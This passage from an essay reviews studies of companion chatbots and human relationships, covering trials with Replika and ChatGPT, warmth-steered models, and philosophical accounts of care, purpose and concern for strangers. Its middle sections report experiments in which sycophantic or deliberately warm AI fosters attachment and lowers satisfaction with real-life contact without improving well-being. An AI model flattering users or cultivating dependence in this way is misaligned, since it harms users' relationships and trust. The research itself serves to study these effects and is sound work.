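The benefits are harder to find over several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the Replika users were no better or worse off in loneliness, social health or relationships. The comparison group without AI makes this a useful test, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. People who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects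 on their relationships.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

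In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet the warmer versions left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

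The warmth had no measurable benefit for participants outside the conversations. Its estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, which covered loneliness and social connections. The trial was large enough to rule out anything but a small average effect over a month. However, it compared warm AI with cold AI, and its comparison with people who had only one conversation wasn't randomized. Kirk and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a warmer manner creates attachment without improving well-being, but weaker evidence about whether people would be better off without AI.

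### Do people see less of each other?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial that measured contact with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

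By the end of the trial, people felt slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, with an estimated change of −0.02 in each. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have had the same effect. The trial did assign conversation topics at random, which supports a narrower finding that people assigned to discuss personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked.

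Newspapers focused more on the heavy users, who were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after accounting for how lonely and social they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused the difference. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably have been lonelier, gone out less and spent more time with ChatGPT, whatever effect ChatGPT had on him.

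Flattering AI may affect how much people enjoy each other's company before it affects how often they meet. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that actively agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no AI. People with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-life contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent as much time with other people as before.

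The likely reason is that the agreeable AI changed what people compared their friends with. Those who used the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the agreeable AI. In an earlier experiment in the same project, people who had just talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt they had already talked about the problem enough. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, flattery raised the standard by which people judge whether a relationship is satisfying.

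The drop in satisfaction was small. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) note in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the main estimates compare flattering AI with neutral AI, although the experiment also had a group that used no AI. The result is therefore stronger evidence against flattery than against AI. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three versions, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

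The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive than its title suggests. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for in-person time, involvement with chatbots was no longer significantly associated with well-being.

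Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace people. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people became involved with chatbots or was already low. The links were also weak. A person one standard deviation more involved than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and the associated loss of well-being was about 0.02.

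They argue more convincingly that people who don't use AI can lose out too. If the teacher stays in with her AI, her friend eats alone, even if he has never used a chatbot. All the trials above measured only the users, so their results could show that users are perfectly content and miss a decline in the lives of people who used to see them. The decline could also spread, since someone whose friends are busy with AI has more reason to try it himself.

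*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of this research, concludes that displacement has appeared in some groups of users but that nobody has measured it as a causal effect across a population. That seems right, but the conclusion is based on models from 2025 or earlier that people mostly used for a few minutes a day. It can't rule out much larger effects from a superhuman companion that someone had known since childhood.

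### Which roles AI could fill

Philosophers and psychologists have asked which parts of a relationship AI could supply in principle. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, start from the observation that people judge the same behaviour differently in different relationships. Refusing to discuss loneliness is appropriate for a maths tutoring chatbot but not for one in a mental health app. They distinguish four functions of relationships, and most relationships combine several of them.

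| Function | What AI can offer | What it seems to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Care, or meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment | Patient help at any hour | Needs of its own, felt empathy, and concern that would survive a change in its programming |
| Transaction, or fair exchange | Fast and tireless work | Any benefit to itself, since the payment goes to the company |
| Hierarchy, or directing and obeying | Knowledge and consistent decisions | Moral responsibility for giving an order or refusing one |
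| Mating, or sex, romance and reproduction | Flirtation and role-play | Desire, and the ability to have children with someone |

On this account, AI could look after the teacher very well, but she couldn't look after it in return. Its attention would also be weaker evidence that it cares about her, because an AI that can talk to a million people at once gives up nothing to talk to her. When her friend gives up a Saturday to help her move house, she learns that he cares about her more than about having the day to himself.

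Earp and colleagues also emphasise that a company usually stands behind the AI. They compare the company with parents who hire a nanny. The parents pay her and set her hours, but they love the child, so if they had to let her go they would try to make the parting easy for the child. A company doesn't love its users, and it can raise the price, change the companion's personality, as Replika's maker did, or close the service. An open model would avoid most of this risk, but it would still have nothing at stake in the relationship.

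Ruan and colleagues summarise a related argument from psychologists that close relationships require people to confide in each other, build up shared experiences, negotiate and make sacrifices. The argument about shared experience depends partly on chatbots' poor memory, which engineers can fix. Confiding is harder to imitate, because a chatbot that has no fears can only make them up. Developers could build a stubborn companion to negotiate with, but its user would know that she could always switch it off or choose an easier one, which she can't do with her brother when they disagree about their father's driving.

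Francesca Righetti and colleagues (2020) pooled many studies of couples and found that people who were willing to make sacrifices for their partners tended to be happier, though those who actually made them tended to be slightly less happy. In two examples from Ruan and colleagues, Alice collects Bill from the airport although she dislikes driving, and Bill moves to Palo Alto for Alice's career. With superhuman AI, a car could collect Bill by itself, and Alice might not have a career. People could still make sacrifices for each other, but fewer of those sacrifices would help.

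### Bostrom on the purposes that remain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case of this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagined a "solved world", in which technology can do practically anything and societies have dealt with war, poverty and injustice, and asked what people would have left to do in it. He didn't predict that such a world would come about.

Losing one's job is the milder problem, because most people can think of other ways to spend their time, but Bostrom argued that many of those would become pointless too. People would have less reason to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their heads. Robots might even be better at some of the tasks involved in looking after children.

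Some good things would survive even if people no longer needed to make an effort, such as pleasure, beauty and activities people enjoy for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball in the hole, but only by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in would be useless to her.

Bostrom's most relevant suggestion is that people can give each other purposes. Suppose the friend is getting married and wants the teacher to write a speech. An AI could write a funnier one, but he wants to hear hers. If she cares about what he wants, she has a reason to write it herself, however good AI becomes. Traditions can give people similar reasons. A family may want to sing at a grandfather's funeral themselves, even if a machine could sing better.

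This would restore some of what people lose when AI makes their help unnecessary. The friend still needs the teacher for the speech, even though he no longer needs her advice. If he really wants the speech, his request is no more contrived than most weddings. It would be somewhat contrived if he asked only to keep her occupied, as a parent gives a toddler a plastic steering wheel.

Some people would have far more of such purposes than others. A popular woman might have more requests than she could meet, while a man without friends would have none, and the government couldn't make up the difference with money. Someone who can say "only you will do" also has power over the person they say it to. The teacher's father might insist that she visit every Sunday even though a robot could do everything he needs, and she would find him harder to refuse than a bus company.

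Someone with an adequate income and a capable AI would be freer to leave a bad partner, so she would be more likely to stay only in relationships she wanted. Her relationships might be fewer and less secure, but she would have chosen a larger share of them.

### Could friendship protect strangers?

People who still needed their friends and families would have reasons to treat them well. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (1997) argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. Someone who values a friendship needs no further argument for visiting her friend in hospital. This gives friends and relatives a claim on each other even if, because of AI, they no longer need each other's help, but it doesn't give strangers such a claim.

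The claim could extend to strangers because most of them are somebody's friend. Eva Kittay similarly pointed out that everyone is some mother's child. The teacher cares about her friend, he cares about his cousin, and so on. But if her concern halves with each step, her friend counts for half as much as she does, and a stranger six steps away counts for one sixty-fourth. If the friend and the stranger both wanted the same flat, the stranger would have to need it 32 times as much before she favored him. Worse, this chain of concern leaves out people with no friends or family, who most need protection.

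People could also support fair rules to protect their friends, who are strangers to everyone else. The teacher wants hospitals to treat her friend decently wherever he falls ill, so she has a reason to back a rule that protects every patient. This is a better argument, but it is a version of mutual advantage and has the same weakness as Hume's and Gauthier's theories. A group of friends who own a hospital and never use any other would have no such reason to support the rule.

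There is evidence that strong private ties can conflict with concern for strangers. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019) found that people in Italian provinces with more marriages between cousins donated less blood, and that diplomats from countries with tighter kinship left more parking fines unpaid in New York. These are correlations, and the families involved often relied on each other for work and protection. Friends come from more varied backgrounds than cousins do, and may give people more contact with outsiders.

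However, many people are honest towards strangers with whom they have no tie. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Staff tried to return 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. They had some motive other than friendship, perhaps a wish not to see themselves as thieves. But like the earlier evidence about fairness, this evidence comes from societies where strangers still need each other.

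Friendship could still help less directly. A person who has loved someone knows from experience that another life can matter as much as her own, and with a little imagination she can see that a stranger's life matters that much to the stranger. But this step relies on the principle that people count whether or not we care about them. Loving someone isn't enough to make a person accept that principle, since many devoted fathers have owned slaves.
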